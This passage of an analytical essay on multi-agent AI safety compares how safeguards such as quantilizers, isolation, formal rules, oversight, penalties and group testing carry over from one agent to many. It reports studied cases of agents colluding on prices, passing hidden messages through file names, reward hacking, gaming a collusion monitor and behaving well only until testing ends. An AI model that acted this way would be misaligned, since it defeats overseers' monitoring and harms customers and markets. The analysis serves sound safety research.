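| Input spoofing and filtering | Market regulation and data poisoning | No for false evidence, yes for hidden evidence |
| Goal co-option | Computer security | No for attacks on one agent, partly for spread between agents |

The catalogue by Li and colleagues also covers spoofing and co-option under other headings. Besides the nine benchmarks on multi-agent risks, it lists eleven that focus on prompt injection (five) or agents' memory (seven), with one counted in both groups. The memory benchmarks mostly test how agents handle planted false or harmful material, and much less often whether an agent notices that something true is missing.

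Attacks are probably easier to study because researchers can see whether an attack has worked and companies will pay to stop it. Accidental steering has no attacker to look for, and studying it may require running many agents together in a realistic setting, which few researchers outside large companies can afford to build.

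## Which safeguards carry over from one agent to many

Manheim's 2019 paper reviews the main safeguards known at the time, most of them designed for a single agent, and concludes that they might mitigate many multi-agent failures but would not eliminate them. The table goes through the safeguards one failure mode at a time, which the paper does not do.

| Safeguard | Accidental steering | Coordination failure | Adversarial misalignment | Input spoofing and filtering | Goal co-option |
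|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting optimisation | Agents push less, but their pushes still add up | Spreads agents over similar options | Makes a single trap less effective | Makes a single false item less effective | Little help |
| Isolation | Works if complete | Stops clashes, but also teamwork | Works if complete | Cannot undo earlier poisoning of training data | Works if complete |
| Formal safety rules | Work if they cover the total | Prevent crashes, but not deadlock | Rule out harms listed in advance | Depend on true readings | Fail if the opponent can edit them |
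| Human oversight | Each step may look harmless | Can settle clashes that people notice | People fall for similar tricks | People may see the same false evidence | Can find changed settings |
| Better-specified goals | Agents still need to know the total | Do not supply a convention | Leave less to exploit | Do not check the evidence | The opponent can replace the goal |

### Quantilizers

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that optimisation should be limited because nobody can predict where a metric will break down. A quantilizer limits optimisation without finding that point. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by its metric, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in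 proportion to its base probability.

No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base level, or 10 times when q = 0.1. This limit holds for any kind of harm, even one the metric does not measure.

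Carey shows that the guarantee on overall performance holds only if the base actions are good enough on average and there is a limit to how much the metric understates an action's value. The limit matters because a quantilizer may discard actions with large benefits that the metric misses. In three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that fully optimised a flawed metric. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in one task and did somewhat worse in the other two, which suggests that much of the safety came from the demonstrations.

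The guarantee weakens when harm depends on what several agents do together. If n quantilizers choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities, so

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ × D₁(a₁) × … × Dₙ(aₙ)

With q = 0.1, expected harm can reach 10 times the base level for one agent, 100 times for two and 100,000 times for five.

Suppose five trading programs would each make a large sale on 1% of days under their base distributions, and large sales rank in the top tenth for expected profit. As quantilizers sampling from that top tenth, they would each make one on 10% of days. If the market crashes only when all five sell on the same day, the chance of a crash rises from one in 10 billion to one in 100,000, the full 100,000-fold increase. If three large sales are enough, it rises from about one in 100,000 to one in 117. The second increase is only about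 870-fold but far more dangerous, so the factor is of little use without the base rate. If each sale did separate damage, expected damage would rise only tenfold.

To keep the worst case for all five at a factor of 10, each agent would have to choose from its top 63% of actions, which is hardly optimising. With ten agents, the figure is 79%. An owner who controls all five could instead restore the factor of 10 by applying one quantilizer to their joint plan. Rival owners, however, are unlikely to have a joint base distribution they all trust.

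The calculation also assumes the copies choose independently. If five copies drew the same random number, they would all sell on 10% of days, a billion times the base rate. A single agent can have the same problem over time. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* warns in a comment that correlations between trading days can multiply the harm, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming costs are independent.

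Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to ensure that the agents it builds are also quantilizers. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a full optimiser if doing so is unusual in the base distribution. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because handing work to other agents has become routine.

Manheim thinks that limiting optimisation can stop an agent from exploiting others but does not protect it from being exploited. This seems too pessimistic for simple attacks. A visitor who limits optimisation by picking at random from the top tenth of 2,000 restaurants has a one in 200 chance of choosing the one with forty fake reviews. But if that restaurant's owner adds 100 fake listings, all with top ratings, her chance of picking one of them is about 48%. Random choice also helps when a hundred visitors use the same list, because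 it spreads them across different restaurants.

Other methods adjust how hard a language model optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an algorithm for finding the setting at which the true reward peaks, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers. Both correct a metric that fails when a single model optimises it, so they would not help in Manheim's model of group overoptimisation, where no agent's metric fails until the other agents optimise too.

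### Isolation and formal rules

A sealed-off agent is safe from other agents, but it cannot trade, book a table or work on a shared codebase. Partial isolation is more practical but less reliable. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they used file names to leave each other messages. Isolation can also cause the clashes it is meant to prevent, as it did when the coding agents changed the same code without knowing about each other.

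Formal rules can work very well where people understand the system. Manheim's example is a model for self-driving cars by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which relies on the well-understood physics of keeping cars apart. A simple rule of this kind sets the distance to the car in front. If both cars travel at speed v, the rear car reacts after time t and brakes at rate b, and the front car can brake at up to B, the gap must be at least

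d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2B

At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, this is about 34 metres. The rear car doesn't have to predict what the other driver wants, because B covers the hardest possible braking, whether the reason is a mistake, malice or a child in the road, so this kind of rule carries over to many agents better than most safeguards. However, few other settings have a physical limit equivalent to B. For example, there is none on how many fake reviews someone can write.

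Rules that prevent harm do not guarantee that anything gets done. Two driverless cars that each wait for the other at a narrow passage are safe, but they never get through. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes safety properties, such as one agent never making an investment before another has calculated the risk, from liveness properties, such as every request eventually getting a response.

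Rules that hold for each agent can also fail for the group. Suppose a support agent can read customer records but cannot contact outsiders, while a marketing agent can email anyone but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if they can exchange messages, together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents this as

{u₁, u₂} → f

where u₁ and u₂ are the two abilities and f is the forbidden result. Spera proves that checking each agent separately cannot rule out such cases. Security researchers have known about this problem for decades, as Spera acknowledges, but the paper also describes a fast way to check a whole group. A program lists the group's combined abilities, adds everything these make possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears.

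Such combinations are common. In 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once, though such a step is not necessarily dangerous. The check finds only combinations that somebody has described in advance. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, lists learning such combinations from records of agents' work as an open problem.

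### Human oversight and better goals

Manheim wrote in 2019 that human oversight was already infeasible in many systems. Coscia's trading software, for example, completed a round of spoofing in about two-thirds of a second. Even in a slow system, an overseer who watches one agent at a time can miss the failure. A person asked to approve profnath's daily price for the book about flies would have seen a small, sensible discount on a rival's price. Only someone watching both sellers would have noticed that their pricing rules together were driving prices up.

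People can help more when agents bring a problem to them. In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents that agreed a truce often asked for a person to step in, and that person could simply have told them which language to use. Replacing the person with AI reviewers is less promising, because adding review did not close the ethics gap in Shen's AI organisations.

Better-specified goals help when the problem is a flawed metric. A health department that adjusts survival rates for how sick the patients were gives surgeons less reason to turn away the sickest. But two drivers with better goals would still not know which side to pull over to, and a fishing group that wants to preserve the whole stock still has to find out what the others are catching.

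### Conventions and shared channels

Other safeguards change how agents interact. A convention, for example, settles in advance which of several equally good options everyone will use. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce its action and the rest follow, because nobody gains by lying or deviating. A similarly simple protocol, taking turns, more than tripled the coding agents' success rate on requests that changed the same code, compared with when they worked unaware of each other.

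Agents that always follow a known convention are easier to exploit. If driverless cars always yield, an impatient driver can push in front of them. Manheim likewise warns that agents can exploit the mechanisms meant to coordinate them.

A shared channel can also help agents cooperate against everyone else. Anthropic suggests that a central forum might help the agents that flooded a job queue, since they could use it to agree on a protocol. Whether this worked would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. But in Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers used their private channel to fix prices. Making such a channel public might help a regulator notice the collusion, but it would not necessarily stop the sellers, who also matched prices through a public listings board.

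### Limits, pauses and staggered updates

A limit on total use directly addresses failures in which individually harmless actions add up to harm. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many people had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. A limit of one booking per person per evening would prevent this, unless the assistant could register under several names.

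Agents often don't impose such limits on themselves. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models share resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs, according to Hammond and colleagues. This is stronger evidence that limits are needed than that they would work. Fixed quotas also waste capacity. If five agents may each use 2 units of a resource that can supply 10, and two of them need nothing, 4 units go unused. Charging more at busy times would waste less, but would favour the agents with the most money.

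Trading halts pause a market when prices move too far too fast. Hammond and colleagues point out that trading stopped briefly during the 2010 crash, and prices recovered soon afterwards, though we can't tell from one episode how much the pause contributed. Similarly, if Amazon had paused any listing whose price doubled within a week, the two booksellers' programs would have stopped after about three rounds, at a few hundred dollars instead of $23.7 million.

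A pause does not fix the cause, though. If the two booksellers had kept the same pricing rules, their prices would have doubled again three days after the pause ended. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins, which makes the fall steeper, and a manipulator might trigger a halt on purpose.

Hammond and colleagues also suggest controlling when models update. This would have helped the two navigation apps whose errors grew by a fifth each time both retrained on the latest data. If they had taken turns retraining, each using the travel times produced by the other's newest forecast, their errors would have shrunk by about 40% on average each time both had retrained. The drawback is that each app would sometimes have to keep using a forecast known to be wrong.

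### Reputation and varied models

Reputation discourages cheating by affecting later deals. Suppose a supplier can gain $900 by defrauding a vending agent, while an honest sale earns $50. If the fraud would end all its future business, the supplier does better to stay honest as long as it expects more than 18 further sales. But if it can return under a new name for $10, it has little to lose. Hammond and colleagues propose identifiers for agents, which would make changing names harder.

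Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose", but it has not tested a reputation system. In its closest experiment, which included one lying informant, the agent had to work out for itself whom to trust, and other agents could not use what it learned. A dependable reputation system would also help cartels. In Vending-Bench Arena, models often undercut the prices they had agreed on, and they would have been less willing to do so if every future partner knew.

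Using different models makes it less likely that all agents will make the same mistake. It may also protect a user whose advisers each have a flaw. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who consults several misaligned agents. The key condition is that the person's preferences lie close to some weighted average of the agents' preferences. For example, one adviser might care too much about price and another too much about quality, while the buyer wants a balance. Collusion between advisers could undermine this protection.

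Variety also makes coordination harder, because different models are less likely to share conventions. In the game with the cat and the dog, pairs of different models scored well below what they would have scored by playing safe. Agents with different names and owners may also not be very different, since a handful of models could be behind most of them.

### Rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a system of penalties. In its simulated market, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Prices fell as output rose, and the firms could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

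Under the penalty system, a monitoring program looked for signs of this in public sales data. A second program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could recover their standing by competing again. In theory, such a system deters collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of a penalty, S its expected cost, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty must cost at least $200.

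| Rule | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

Each figure comes from 90 runs, and penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect, much as a rule in the prompt barely reduced reward hacking in BAITBENCH. The threat of a fine was not enough by itself to prevent collusion, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recorded 427 fines, nearly five per run.

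The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers scored collusion with the same two measures the monitor used: how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The firms may have learned to avoid the pattern that led to fines while still keeping prices high. Their total profit fell by 16%, but some of that drop came from the fines. The prices customers paid would be a better test. Firms could also exploit the monitor. If it fines whichever firm dominates a product, a rival could stop making that product to get the other firm fined.

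Institutions also divide duties so that nobody checks their own work. Waites built a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The software enforces this restriction, which a human reviewer might break. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of drafts as containing fabricated material. In one impossible assignment, the writing agent moved over five rounds from inventing content to refusing and proposing alternatives. Waites made no controlled comparison, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. All the agents also came from one model family, so they could share a blind spot that a second check would miss.

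### Testing agents in groups

Testing agents together before release can reveal failures that no single-agent test would show, such as incompatible conventions, price-fixing or sabotage. It can also find some thresholds, but a developer who tests only five agents will not learn that a sixth would push the total over the limit.

Finding rare failures takes many runs. If something goes wrong in 1% of runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. But 300 runs without a failure are evidence only about how the agent behaves with the partners in the test. Suppose none of those partners can cheat a buying agent, but 5% of the agents it meets later can. More runs with the same partners would not reveal the problem.

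Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with a wide variety of partners, including hostile ones, and giving them opportunities to misbehave when they think nobody is watching. This should catch more failures than testing an agent with copies of itself, which share its conventions. A company may not have access to its rivals' unreleased models, but Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help developers test their agents together.

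A group test that included every agent in use today would still leave out those released next year and those trained specifically to exploit an agent already on the market. KataGo's attackers, for example, learned to beat a version of the program that could no longer adapt. Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing is over. A group test can therefore reveal an unsafe combination, but passing it shows safety only with partners that keep behaving as they did in the test.
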